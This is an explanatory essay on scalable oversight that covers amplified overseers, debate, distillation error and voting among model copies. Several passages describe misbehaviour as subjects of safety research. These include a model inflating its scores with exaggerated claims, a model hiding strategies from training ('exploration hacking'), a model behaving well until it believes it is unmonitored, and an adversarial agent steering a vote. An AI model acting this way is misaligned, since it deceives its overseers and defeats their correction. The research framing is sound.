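# Gaps between an amplified overseer and the model trained on its judgments

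## How an amplified overseer trains a model, and where the two can differ

An amplified overseer is a person, or a judge that people already trust, who uses help from AI systems to evaluate work they could not evaluate alone. The idea is part of scalable oversight, the area of AI safety research that studies how a weaker overseer can supervise a stronger AI system. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), much of that research uses the overseer to produce a training signal, in the form of answers or scores that a model learns from. Because assisted judgment is slow and costly, people would then use the trained model on its own, and it may not behave as the overseer would have wanted.

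Researchers know about that difference from theory and laboratory experiments, because no leading AI company has been documented using these protocols in production, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Companies now commonly use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on feedback from human raters or other AI models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) notes that human ratings are expensive and that machine ratings can be brittle or exploitable.

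### Why people amplify an overseer

Training a model on a task requires a way to judge how well it is doing. A program can judge a game of Go, and a person can judge image labels or whether a simulated car drives well. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) consider tasks where neither a program nor a person can judge performance adequately, such as designing a transit system, setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. They call some of these tasks "beyond human scale" because one person can neither perform them nor understand enough of the situation to judge someone else's performance. Waiting several years to see how the economy grew would provide some feedback on an economic policy, but far too slowly for a model to learn much from it.

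Developers in that position tend to use a measurable proxy that usually tracks what they want. Christiano and colleagues give the example of using user-reported satisfaction as a proxy for long-term benefit to society. A model that maximises reported satisfaction hard enough may learn to deceive users with false appearances or manipulate them into giving high ratings. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target.

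Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the same difficulty by sorting tasks into levels. People can demonstrate some tasks. They cannot demonstrate others, such as a robot's backflip, but can recognize when they are done well. In harder tasks, even a finished and explained answer may have a flaw too subtle for the judge to notice unless someone or something points it out, and that criticism may itself be flawed. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's research plan for AI systems that match or exceed highly skilled people, give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify the whole contract, but if a second AI system can pick out a few lines that defeat the client's purpose, a human can quickly decide whether they really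 do.

In ordinary training on human feedback, a good answer is one the rater approves, whereas amplification changes the standard to what the rater would approve after receiving this kind of help. Shah and colleagues use "amplified oversight" for an approach that aims for feedback, on a single input and output, as good as a human could give if they understood all of the reasons why the AI system produced that output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. No such human exists, so any overseer a company can employ, such as a lawyer with an afternoon and a list of alleged flaws, only approximates this ideal. Part of the shortfall may be hard to eliminate, because most forms of help depend on putting reasons into words, and a model can arrive at an answer through statistical patterns in its data that have no short description in words.

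### Subquestions and debates

The experiments and disputes on this subject involve two ways of helping an overseer. Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, in which a human H splits a question into smaller ones and gives them to copies of X, the model being trained. If the question is where to go on holiday in February, H might ask one copy which places are warm then, another what the flights cost, and another whether a new passport would arrive in time. H then uses their answers to write a reply. Amplify(H, X) is the combined system of H and the copies. It is slower than X alone but should be more capable, assuming that several coordinated copies can solve problems that one copy can't.

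Distillation makes the result fast again: engineers train a model to give directly the answers that the composite reached slowly. If X(n) is the model after n rounds, a round of iterated amplification is

X(n+1) ← train on the answers of Amplify(H, X(n)).

X(0) answers at random, so the composite is effectively H alone, and X(1) learns the simple answers that H can give unaided. H with copies of X(1) can answer slightly harder questions, which X(2) learns to answer, and the model continues to train toward a target modestly better than itself. If H asks three subquestions every time and each copy is perfect, X(2) does the work of four people like H, X(3) of thirteen, and X(10) of 29,524.

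The trained model answers in one go, without this organisation, and perhaps by shortcuts that H would never have used. The subquestions are used only to produce its training data. Christiano and colleagues consider answering in one go a benefit, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than treating it whole. In their trials, they used simple algorithmic tasks, replaced the human with a hand-written program, and ran the rounds as one continuous process. They also trained a second model, H′, to predict H's subquestions and final answers, which would reduce the time needed from a real human.

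*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes the limit of this process, if nothing goes wrong, as a massive tree of humans who consult one another, called HCH ("Humans Consulting HCH"). Reaching that limit requires a perfect predictor over all possible inputs, which would take infinite training data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time.

The other form of help is debate before a judge. Two AI debaters each state an answer and then take turns making short statements. A human decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side wins while the other loses. In an example from Irving and colleagues about choosing a holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two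 weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears a single line of argument rather than a full list of pros and cons. That line is still evidence about the arguments left out, because each debater had an incentive to choose the one most damaging to the other.

Debate relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true and both players play perfectly, a limited judge can settle much harder questions than it could alone. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a program H that runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this program can settle questions in the class P. If a model can supply a supporting answer x for the program to check, the program can settle statements of the form ∃x H(q, x), which make up the class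 NP. If an opponent can then reply with y, the form becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), which means that some answer survives every reply. With a polynomial number of turns, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

For example, suppose Alice states how many primes there are below some enormous number, and how many of them are in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob names a half with a false count. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. After enough halvings, they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check.

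Irving and colleagues offer all this as an analogy. No practical system plays perfectly, and although they hope debaters will stay honest when play is nearly perfect, they concede that this is far from a solid argument. Human judges also tend to favour conclusions they already believe. Experimental results are mixed. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites studies in which judges were more accurate with a debate than with a single model that argued unopposed and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. But in experiments that Shah and colleagues review, where the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate did not do significantly better than asking a weak AI judge directly.

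Debate, like amplification, can be used during training and then dropped. The trained model can give a user its opening answer without an opponent or judge.

### Copying the overseer, or scoring well with it

Engineers can use an overseer to train a model in two ways. In imitation training, they collect the overseer's answers and adjust the model to predict them. They minimise the average of −log p(A | Q), where p(A | Q) is the probability that the model gives to the overseer's answer A to a question Q. In training against the overseer, the model writes the answer A, the overseer gives it a score J(Q, A), and reinforcement learning adjusts the model to raise the average score. Christiano and colleagues used imitation in their experiments but suspected that many important applications would need a reward instead. Debate uses a reward from the start, since the debaters train to win.

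Suppose H and the helpers from the February holiday example have advised thousands of travellers. A model trained to imitate them will get most cases right. But then a traveller has an unusual passport problem that was rare in the training examples. The overseer would have asked about it and recommended Alaska. The model recommends Bali, because in February the overseer usually recommended somewhere warm. Training didn't reward this mistake; the model failed to imitate the overseer.

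Suppose the model now writes the proposals and the overseer scores them, with helpers who check passports and fares but take hotel descriptions on trust. Some proposals will happen to describe the hotel a little too generously. Those proposals score higher, so reinforcement learning makes them more common. After enough training, the model claims a sea view for every hotel, which raises its scores but leaves the travellers no better off.

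Even if imitation is safer, training on reward has an advantage. Irving and colleagues point out that a model trained by imitation cannot go beyond its examples, except by smoothing out their unsystematic errors. A model trained on scores can find answers that the overseer could never have produced but can recognise as good. Unfortunately, the search that finds those answers also turned up the sea views.

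### Where the gaps open

Four things are easy to run together here, and the holiday keeps them apart:

- true quality: whether the trip would in fact suit the traveller;
- the idealised overseer's verdict: what H would decide with unlimited help, unlimited reflection and no slips;
- the verdict of the overseer used in training: what H did decide, with those helpers, in the time available;
- the trained model's behaviour: what it recommends when the next traveller comes along.

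Rudner and Toner (2021) drew a simpler version of this distinction for policymakers in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*. They separate the ideal specification (what the designer wants, such as a robot that moves a mug without breaking anything), the design specification (the formula the designer uses in its place) and the revealed specification (what the robot does). Amplification needs one more level because its design specification is a judge that itself approximates a better judge.

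Even the idealised overseer might miss true quality. Hubinger says that whether HCH is aligned depends on which humans are in the tree and what policies they follow. Shah and colleagues mention an AI system that designs a new chemical compound without knowing that the compound has destructive properties. An overseer who understood all of the system's reasons would not learn about those properties from them. People can reject amplification on these grounds alone. The three ways a model comes to differ from its overseer are separate problems, listed later.

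Distillation error is the difference between what the overseer used in training would answer and what the model trained to copy it answers. The traveller with the odd passport is an example.

The overseer used in training can drift further from the idealised one with each round, because errors compound. The copies of X(n) that help H already make mistakes, which make H's answers worse, and X(n+1) learns from those answers before becoming the next helper. Suppose each helper is wrong 1% of the time, H needs ten subanswers, and any wrong subanswer makes H's answer wrong. If the mistakes are independent, H is wrong about 10% of the time. If exact copies of H then become the helpers for questions that also need ten subanswers, the error rate rises to about 63%. This estimate is pessimistic, since a person will often notice an absurd subanswer and ask again.

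In overseer exploitation, the model shifts towards outputs that the overseer used in training rates too highly. It is identified by a pair of answers a and a′ where J(Q, a′) > J(Q, a) even though a′ is no better than a. In an experiment, reward keeps rising while quality does not.

No such pair exists for an ideal judge whose scores follow true quality, because there a higher score just means a better answer. Exploitation therefore reveals something about the overseer: the one used in training fell short of the ideal, and better help might close the hole. Distillation error is different. Give an ideal judge's answers to a model of limited size, on a limited set of questions, and it will still get some of them wrong and have to guess at the rest. (Reinforcement learning against an ideal judge could go wrong too. The model might never hit on the best answer, or might behave badly on questions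 unlike those in training. It could not, however, earn a high score it didn't deserve.)

The routes also overlap, because the overseer used in training often contains copies, such as H′. Irving and colleagues propose that a model trained to predict the human's verdicts should judge most debates, since human time is expensive. This predictor has its own distillation error, which a model trained against it can exploit even on questions where the human would have judged correctly. Shah and colleagues describe a familiar example. Reward models, which predict raters' preferences, tend to favour longer responses, possibly because informative answers in the raters' data happened to be long. Raters may have some taste for length themselves, in which case the bias comes partly from them and partly from the reward model.

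### Two problems in developers' own plans

Google DeepMind's plan separates the work of getting a good oversight signal from the work of training robustly on it. Shah and colleagues link this division to two sources of misalignment. The first is specification gaming, where the reward or the training data is flawed, and they propose amplified oversight to address it. The second is goal misgeneralisation, where the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but produces undesired outputs in new situations. Better judgments on the same training data do not rule out goal misgeneralisation, because the unintended goal may be consistent with all of them.

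They also expect that amplified oversight will take too many resources to apply to every action, even if it can determine whether any given action is acceptable. They think a limited amount will likely prevent harm in the average case but may miss rare failures, such as a model that behaves well until it meets compelling evidence that it is no longer in training. Their remedies include searching for inputs that cause failures and training on those, continuing to train after deployment, and delegating most of the judging to AI models that need fewer resources. These judges will be less accurate than the amplified overseer, which the plan in effect accepts so that the model can be trained on more verdicts. They will also typically be weaker than the model they watch, so they need to recognise when to refer a case upwards.

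Researchers led by the UK AI Security Institute divide the matter in a similar way. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, outline the argument a company might one day make for a model that learned honesty through debate and now does AI research inside the company. The company would have to defend four claims:

1. training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play;
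2. debaters who play that well make mistakes in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases;
3. with continued training, the error rate in use stays below a limit ε;
4. a system with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The claim about mistakes under good play concerns the verdicts that debate produces. The claims about reaching such play and keeping the error rate low afterwards concern what the model learns from those verdicts, and they could fail even if the debate game were sound. For example, a model might avoid strategies that would earn high reward so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues have early ideas for ruling this out but no robust method, and they do not think a strong safety case of this kind is possible yet. Their last claim allows for remaining errors by restricting the system to settings where a few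 bad decisions can do only a little damage before the next round of training, such as research in a datacentre with no outside connection.

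## Iterated amplification on five algorithmic tasks

A model that helps produce the answers it trains on can learn from its own mistakes. Christiano and colleagues ran the first experiments on whether iterated amplification works despite this risk. They used puzzles with known answers so they could measure how often the model, X, and its overseer were right, but they never trained X on those answers.

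### The puzzles and the training loop

In each puzzle, X receives a set of facts, called the context, and must answer questions about it. In permutation powering, the context is a rule σ that rearranges 64 elements and never sends two of them to the same place. The question is where an element x ends up after σ is applied k times, written σ^k(x). H, here a hand-written program, splits each question into easier ones.

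| Puzzle | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Apply σ half as many times, then do the same again | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | What is the value of a variable defined as f(y, z)? | Find y and z, then look up f(y, z) | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do the values of f add up to over all strings that match 0\*\*1\*\*? | Put 0 and then 1 in place of the first star, and add the two results | 10,000 |
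| Union find | Which label belongs to the tree that contains x? | Find a vertex on the way to the labelled one, and ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How far is it from s to t? | Find the first vertex on the way, ask how far it is from there, and add one | 24,000 |

H never sees the whole context. It can ask "primitive" questions, such as what σ(x) is, which go to an always-correct lookup instead of to X. H can also answer "?" when the subanswers are inconsistent or don't determine an answer. In shortest path, for example, H asks X for the first vertex on the path and then checks that an edge leads there. Permutation powering has no such check, so H has to rely on X's answer.

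Four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers sampled questions with X's help, and the software records every subquestion, subanswer and final answer.
2. H′, the model that stands in for H, learns from these transcripts.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
4. X learns to give those answers directly.

The overseer that trains X is therefore Amplify(H′, X), which can be wrong if H′ mispredicts what H would do or if X gives a bad subanswer. H′ has to keep learning throughout training because the subanswers it receives change as X improves.

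The experimenters started with small puzzles, such as permutations of eight elements, and worked up to 64. They raised the size whenever X matched at least 85% of its overseer's answers, not counting "?" answers. They could apply this rule without an answer key, but X could also meet it by matching wrong answers. About half of the training questions came from the current size and most of the others from smaller ones, so X kept practising what it had learned earlier.

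For comparison, Christiano and colleagues also trained models on the correct answers by ordinary supervised learning. Amplification learned all five puzzles almost as quickly, using about twice as much computation per question. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to H. This saves only the expert's time, because X still trained on a very large number of answers, which H′ and X produced and nobody checked for correctness.

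The closest precedent is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by using search to improve on its network's moves and then training the network on the improved play. AlphaZero also learned from who won each game, which gave it an outside check. Amplification had no outside check on its final answers and relied on H's way of splitting questions and on the facts it looked up. The result therefore counts against the worry that a model trained on outputs it helped generate must end up giving nonsense answers. But the puzzles favored the method, because the facts were reliable and H was a program that always split questions correctly.

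### How errors grow with depth

In permutation powering, H relies on the identity σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x)) and applies σ once more at the end if the exponent is odd. To find σ^45(x), H asks X for σ^22(x) and gets y, then asks for σ^22(y) and gets z, and finally looks up σ(z). X can learn to answer for exponent 22 only after it has learned 11, because H uses X's answers for 11 to produce the answers for 22 that X learns from. In the same way, X must learn 5 before 11, and 2 before 5.

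These exponents fall into five levels. H can square or cube a permutation with lookups alone, so exponents 2 and 3 are level one. Exponents 4 to 7 are level two, and the ranges keep doubling in size through level five, which covers exponents 32 to 63.

Christiano and colleagues plotted accuracy at each level and found that X was always less accurate than its overseer at the same level, which they attributed to X being trained to imitate the overseer. The overseer at level d+1 was also slightly less accurate than X at level d, because it needs several correct answers from X to answer one question correctly.

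They published curves and no formula, but some illustrative arithmetic shows what the pattern could lead to. Let e(d) be the share of questions that X gets wrong at level d. The overseer at the next level needs two answers from X, so it is wrong about 2e(d) of the time. X copies those mistakes and adds some of its own, on a share δ of the questions:

e(d+1) = 2e(d) + δ.

Lookups are never wrong, so e(0) = 0. If δ is 0.1%, X's error rates at levels one through five are 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.7%, 1.5% and 3.1%. In general, e(d) = (2^d − 1)δ.

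The calculation assumes that H′ makes no mistakes, that the two subanswers fail independently, that δ is the same at every level and that X copies every mistake its overseer makes. It also assumes that mistakes are rare. At level ten, the formula gives an impossible 102%, while multiplying the probabilities properly gives about 64%. The assumption that a wrong first subanswer ruins the result is close to exact in this puzzle. Since σ never sends two elements to the same place, a correct second step from the wrong element can't arrive at the right one, and only a second mistake could repair the first.

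The recurrence also describes training that has settled. Before then, X keeps improving at the lower levels after it has started on the higher ones, and the overseer's answers improve with it, so X's early mistakes need not persist.

The assumption that matters most is that X copies everything. Suppose X repeats only a share r of its overseer's mistakes and gets the other questions right. Then

e(d+1) = 2r·e(d) + δ.

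If r is below one half, the error rate levels off at δ/(1 − 2r). With r = 0.4 and δ = 0.1%, it is about 0.34% at level five and stays below 0.5% at any depth. With r = 0.6, it keeps growing, but more slowly than before.

The threshold is one half because H asks X two questions. If H needed ten subanswers, as in the earlier estimate about the holiday, r would have to be below one tenth. Splitting a question into more parts makes each part easier, but X then has to avoid a larger share of its overseer's mistakes.

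### Which mistakes the model copies

Richard Möhn began a follow-up in 2019 with funding from Christiano. In *Announcing the Farlamp project*, he explained that he wanted to know whether amplification raises or lowers the failure rate when the overseer sometimes fails. If it raises the rate, the method would need a separate step to make answers more reliable, such as a vote among several copies. He planned to adapt the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, inject failures into the overseer and measure the effect.

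Möhn got as far as supervised experiments with a tiny model on easy tasks. He left alignment research in 2020. By his own account, all but one of his results either confirmed that he understood the code or were useless because of mistakes he had made. He found the remaining result encouraging because X learned to be more reliable than the overseer that trained it. One result from a tiny model is weak evidence, and it seems to contradict the 2018 curves, where X was always less accurate than the overseer.

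The arithmetic above suggests how both could be true. X is more accurate than its overseer if it avoids more of the overseer's mistakes than it adds of its own. In 2018, H made no mistakes, so the overseer's errors came from X's own subanswers and from H′, and few of them may have been easy for X to avoid. Möhn added failures from outside. If these occurred roughly at random, X could not predict them and would have learned the usual answer instead.

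Take a type of question that the overseer answers correctly 90% of the time, with its mistakes scattered over the 63 other elements. In imitation training, X does best when its probabilities match the overseer's frequencies. X would give the correct element a probability of 90% and every wrong one about 0.16%. If X then always gives its most probable answer, it is right every time. (If it picks answers at random according to those probabilities, it is wrong as often as the overseer, so the gain depends on how people use the model.)

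Suppose the overseer forgets the last application of σ whenever the exponent is odd. This mistake is predictable, so a model that predicts the overseer well will make it too. More training examples reinforce the mistake, and nothing in the data identifies it as one.

X's own mistakes are more likely to be of this second type. The helpers are copies of X, so if X consistently fails on certain permutations, they do too. Christiano and colleagues used helpers whose parameters averaged X's over about 1,000 training batches, which made early runs more stable. This averaging could remove mistakes that come and go between batches, but not ones that X makes throughout.

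More recently, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tested a related set-up in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*. They trained small models on problems with correct answers, then let each model answer slightly harder problems and learn from its own answers. Mistakes can return as training data, as they can in amplification, but this method is not amplification because it does not split the questions. In one task, the models added numbers written with the last digit first. They began with numbers of up to 16 digits, went up by one digit per round, and reached 100 digits with almost perfect accuracy.

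Addition in the normal order went worse, and accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. The models' wrong answers were often too short, so Lee and colleagues removed any answer much shorter than the longest in its batch. With that filter, accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits. The filter needs no answer key, but someone first had to notice that wrong answers tend to be short.

The researchers also planted mistakes to see which kinds do the most damage. In some runs they replaced answers with random numbers of the same length. In others they imitated the models' natural mistakes by changing the last few digits by one or deleting some of them. The imitations did more harm than the random numbers. So the models' natural mistakes resemble the kind that training is worse at removing, which makes a low r less likely.

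The models also tolerated more planted mistakes after 20 rounds than after five. They kept repeating specific wrong answers from their training data, and got worse on those examples over time, but still learned to add longer numbers correctly. Lee and colleagues think the models treated the bad examples as outliers. With enough planted mistakes, however, accuracy on the next length fell sharply. When a model was already weak, training it on more of its own answers made it worse.

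A caveat to Möhn's result is that errors can grow from level to level even when X is more reliable than its overseer. If the overseer at level d+1 is wrong twice as often as X at level d, X must make at most half as many mistakes as its overseer to keep the error rate from rising.

### Training on the questions the overseer will ask

This arithmetic holds only if X has been trained on the subquestions. Suppose the engineers only care about exponents from 32 to 63 and train X only on those. H would ask X about exponents from 16 to 31, which X has never seen. X's subanswers would be useless, so the overseer's answers would be useless too, and X would be trained on them.

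Christiano and colleagues therefore chose their training questions so that every subquestion was reasonably likely to appear as a question on its own. For permutation powering, they picked one of the five levels with equal probability, then an exponent within that level. If they had picked exponents uniformly from 2 to 63, about half of the questions would have been at level five and only 3% at level one, which all the other levels depend on.

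This was easy because they knew in advance what H would ask. On a realistic task, the engineers would start with the questions that interest them and have to work out which subquestions follow, including those that arise only after a wrong subanswer. For example, a helper asked about a holiday in Bali might wrongly reply that Bali is in the Caribbean. H might then ask about Caribbean flights and hurricanes, questions that nobody planning for Bali would have put in the training set.

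Research on imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying an expert, has a well-known result about this. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, discuss a model that disagrees with the expert on a share ε of the situations that the expert encounters. If each step costs at most 1, then over T steps the model's total cost J satisfies

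J(model) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε.

The square appears because the model has T chances to make a first mistake, and that mistake could put it in unfamiliar situations where it gets up to T further steps wrong. For ten steps and ε = 0.1%, the bound allows 0.1 extra mistakes on average, compared with 0.01 if mistakes didn't spread. The result comes from earlier work by Ross and Bagnell, and in some problems the number of extra mistakes does grow this fast.

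Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a human driver. More laps from the driver didn't help, because a good driver's laps all look alike and rarely show how to recover from the edge of the track. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so the program that copied it often got stuck right in front of one.

Their remedy, DAgger, lets the trained program play, records the situations it gets into, asks the expert what to do in each, and trains again on everything collected so far. After 15 rounds, the kart no longer fell off the track. DAgger's extra cost is roughly uTε, where u is the most that a single mistake can add to the total if the expert takes over immediately afterwards, and ε now measures mistakes in the situations the program itself reaches. When the expert can recover quickly, u is small and the cost grows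 in proportion to T.

The 2018 training loop partly resembles DAgger, because H's transcripts include the current X's subanswers, even bad ones, and H′ learns from how H responds to them. But H chooses every subquestion in those transcripts, so if H′ later generates an unusual one, it may have to continue from a transcript unlike any of H's. This probably mattered little here, since answering a question took at most ten calls to H′, but an economic policy analysis could require much longer chains of calls.

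Later work has shown that quadratic growth can be avoided in some cases. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) reanalyses plain imitation from recorded examples, trained with the same −log p loss that language models use. It assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the model can represent the expert exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. Under these assumptions, the model's shortfall in reward relative to the expert grows only in proportion to the number of steps. If the total reward is capped, for instance because a whole answer is marked right or wrong, the bound does not depend on the number of steps. Quadratic growth can still occur if the expert acts partly at random, or if the model uses separate parameters for each step.

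The distilled model X may well fail the condition about representing the expert, since it has to produce in one call what its overseer produced with several. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this situation and gives the distillation of a powerful teacher into a weaker student as an example. Suppose the best available model differs from the teacher by ε² on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions. Ordinary training to predict the next token (roughly, the next word or part of a word) can produce a model whose difference from the teacher is proportional to ε²H, where H here is the length of the answer.

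Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no objective that sums per-token losses can avoid this growth in the worst case. A different method avoids it in principle but takes too much computation to be practical. The problem could hardly have shown up in the 2018 puzzles, because an answer in permutation powering is only two symbols long. An overseer that writes ten-page reports would be much harder to copy.

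### What the experiments leave untested

Christiano and colleagues say that their experiments provide no evidence about whether humans can break down interesting real-world tasks, or whether a model could learn to imitate them if they can. H was a program that always split its questions correctly. A person might overlook a subquestion, phrase it ambiguously, or combine good subanswers badly.

"Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts" gives reasons for optimism that several copies of the model being trained, X, can outperform one. To compare two designs for a transit system, a person could ask copies of X about building costs, delays and which groups of passengers each design serves badly, and weigh the answers. Organisations of people often outperform individuals, and copies of X should be easier to coordinate because they have no office politics. The copies don't have to work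 together efficiently. X can still learn from ten copies that together do only 10% better than one alone.

That last argument is a good reason to think X can improve. It is a weaker reason to expect reliability, because an overseer that is better than X on average can still make mistakes that X will copy.

The puzzles also had known answers, which the experimenters didn't use in training but did use to confirm that X was right and to measure the gap at each level. On an economic policy question, engineers could still measure how often X agrees with its overseer, but high agreement could mean either that both are right or that both have the same blind spot. Checking a sample by hand also becomes harder for any person as deeper questions require larger teams of helpers.

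X learned by imitation throughout, so the case for a low r doesn't carry over directly to training on reward. If an overseer makes a mistake once in a thousand questions, imitation gives the model no incentive to make it more often, but training on reward may lead the model to make it every time, as with the sea views. Möhn had planned to repeat his experiments with reinforcement learning, but he left the field before getting results from that work.

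## Voting among copies to stop errors from multiplying

Möhn mentioned a vote among copies as one way to stop errors from growing with each round. Paul Christiano had already proposed such a vote in 2016, two years before the puzzle experiments, and called it reliability amplification. It adapts an old computing technique, which is to run an unreliable calculation three times and keep the answer that at least two runs agree on.

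### Three agents and a vote

Christiano describes an agent by its policy, the rule that determines how it responds to what it observes. A benign policy is, roughly, one that doesn't work against the people it serves. He calls a policy A "ε-close" to benign if there is a benign distribution over policies whose total variation distance from A is at most ε. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If ε is 1%, no outcome can be more than one percentage point more likely under A than under the benign distribution.

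A simpler way to model this is as a lottery in which we draw an aligned agent with probability 1 − ε and an adversary with probability ε. Treating every failure as an adversary is pessimistic, but it covers deliberate errors as well as accidental ones.

The task is to use several draws from A to build a slower system that fails less often than A. For a single decision, Christiano would draw three agents, let them talk for a while and have each propose an action. Each agent then votes for every proposal it finds acceptable, and the system picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

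If all three agents are aligned, the result is fine. If two or three are adversaries, the vote is lost, but that happens only about 3ε² of the time, or 0.03% when ε is 1%. One adversary among three is much more common, at about 3ε, or 3%. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the adversary's a third of the time, which brings the failure rate back to ε. So the scheme lowers the failure rate only if the two aligned agents can recognise each other or a good proposal more often than chance.

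If aligned agents can always agree and spot a bad proposal, voting reduces the failure rate from ε to the order of ε². Christiano regards this as the best case. He expects that aligned agents would sometimes fail to do one or the other, so voting would only divide the failure rate by some constant.

Voting on a series of decisions is harder. Three agents planning a holiday might each start with a different sensible plan, one for Alaska, one for Bali and one for Lisbon. They can vote to book the flight to Bali, but only the agent that proposed it knows the rest of its plan, so if that agent fails later, the other two can't take over. Christiano's scheme therefore needs the agents to work out a shared plan that any of them could continue.

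### How much reliability a vote has to restore

In the best case, voting greatly reduces errors. The earlier overseer makes ten calls, each wrong 1% of the time, and its error rate reached 63% after two rounds. If three copies answer each call and the overseer takes the majority answer, that answer is wrong with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 0.03% when ε is 1%. The chance that at least one of the ten calls goes wrong is then about 0.3%.

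One full cycle of voting and then combining ten answers turns an error rate of ε into roughly 30ε². Starting from 1%, the error rate falls to about 0.3% after one cycle and about 0.03% after two. The cycle reduces errors only if ε is below about one thirtieth, or 3.3%. (The exact threshold is slightly higher, because the approximation counts some failures twice.) If copies start with an error rate of 5%, it rises despite the vote, to 7%, then 13%, then 39%.

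All this assumes that the three copies fail independently. Suppose instead that a fifth of failures are common to all three. At an error rate of 1%, these common failures affect 0.2% of calls, and voting can't remove them. The ten calls then fail about 2.2% of the time, so error grows again.

| Each copy fails | Ten calls, no vote | Ten calls with a three-way vote, independent failures | Ten calls with a three-way vote, a fifth of failures common to all copies |
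|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.3% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 40% | 7% | 14% |

Voting can't correct mistakes that all the copies make. If a fifth of failures are shared in this way, ten calls roughly double the error rate, however small it was, so using better copies doesn't solve the problem. Adding voters doesn't solve it either, because a hundred copies would make the same shared mistakes as three. With ten calls, the error rate shrinks only if fewer than a tenth of failures are shared.

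Voting also takes more agents when they recognise bad proposals imperfectly. If a lone adversary wins the vote one time in ten, a single vote among three agents cuts a 1% failure rate only to about 0.32%, and the chance of a failure somewhere in ten calls is then about 3.2%. Christiano suggests repeating the procedure, with each group that has voted acting as a single voter in the next round. If groups recognise bad proposals as well as single agents do, nine agents are just enough to bring the failure rate over ten calls back to 1%. It takes 27 to reach the 0.3% that three agents achieved in the best case.

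Votes also cost capability. Christiano writes Δ for the capability that one step of reliability amplification loses and R for the factor by which it cuts the failure rate. For one step of capability amplification, the ordinary kind that combines a judge with several copies, Δ′ is the capability gained and R′ is the factor by which the failure rate rises. The two kinds of step can improve both qualities together if

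Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R.

The logarithms are there because failure rates multiply, while this rough accounting treats capability as additive. If R′ is 10 and R is 3, it takes about 2.1 votes to cancel the increase in failure rate from one capability step (log 10 / log 3 ≈ 2.1). That step must therefore add more than 2.1 times the capability that one vote removes.

In the best case, the condition is easy to meet once ε is small. Some fixed number of capability steps will make up for the capability lost in a vote, and those steps together raise the failure rate by a fixed factor, while the vote's factor R keeps growing as ε falls. In general, Christiano thought the condition quite plausible but far from certain. He also thought that if reliability amplification didn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to the approach of building a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

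He saw less need for voting when a model trains on reward. If an overseer gives a wrong score 1% of the time, and scores run from 0 to 1, the average reward for an action changes by at most 0.01, so the model should still avoid very bad actions. This works when the overseer fails at random, but it doesn't help with the exaggerated sea views, because the overseer makes the same mistake every time.

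### What could defeat the vote

One of the difficulties Christiano himself listed is that a question about policy or a holiday may have many right answers, whereas an ordinary computation has one, on which all the uncorrupted runs agree. In his example, there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks among the hundred at random. If agents with different good answers can't come to an agreement, voting can't distinguish the bad answer from the good ones, and no amount of it can reduce the error rate below 1%.

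The scheme also needs agents of roughly equal ability. In a group of two humans and a malicious superintelligence, the superintelligence would have far more than a third of the influence. Even if it could never get an obviously bad proposal through, it could decide between the two human proposals, choosing whichever had a flaw too subtle for the humans to see. The chance of at least one adversary in the group is about 3ε, so adding voters can make this kind of failure more common.

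Agents that spend time arguing and criticising one another have less time to think about the decision. This lost time is part of the capability cost Δ, and Christiano wasn't sure whether anything could make up for it.

The lottery also implicitly assumes that failure depends on which agent we draw and not on the question. If every copy fails on a particular question, the vote is unanimous and wrong. Voting can even make errors more likely. When each copy has a 60% chance of giving the same wrong answer, a majority of three gives it 65% of the time. Reliability amplification does not address such inputs. Christiano treated them as a separate problem, security amplification, which aims to make them rarer and harder for an attacker to find.

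### A million moves with one right answer each

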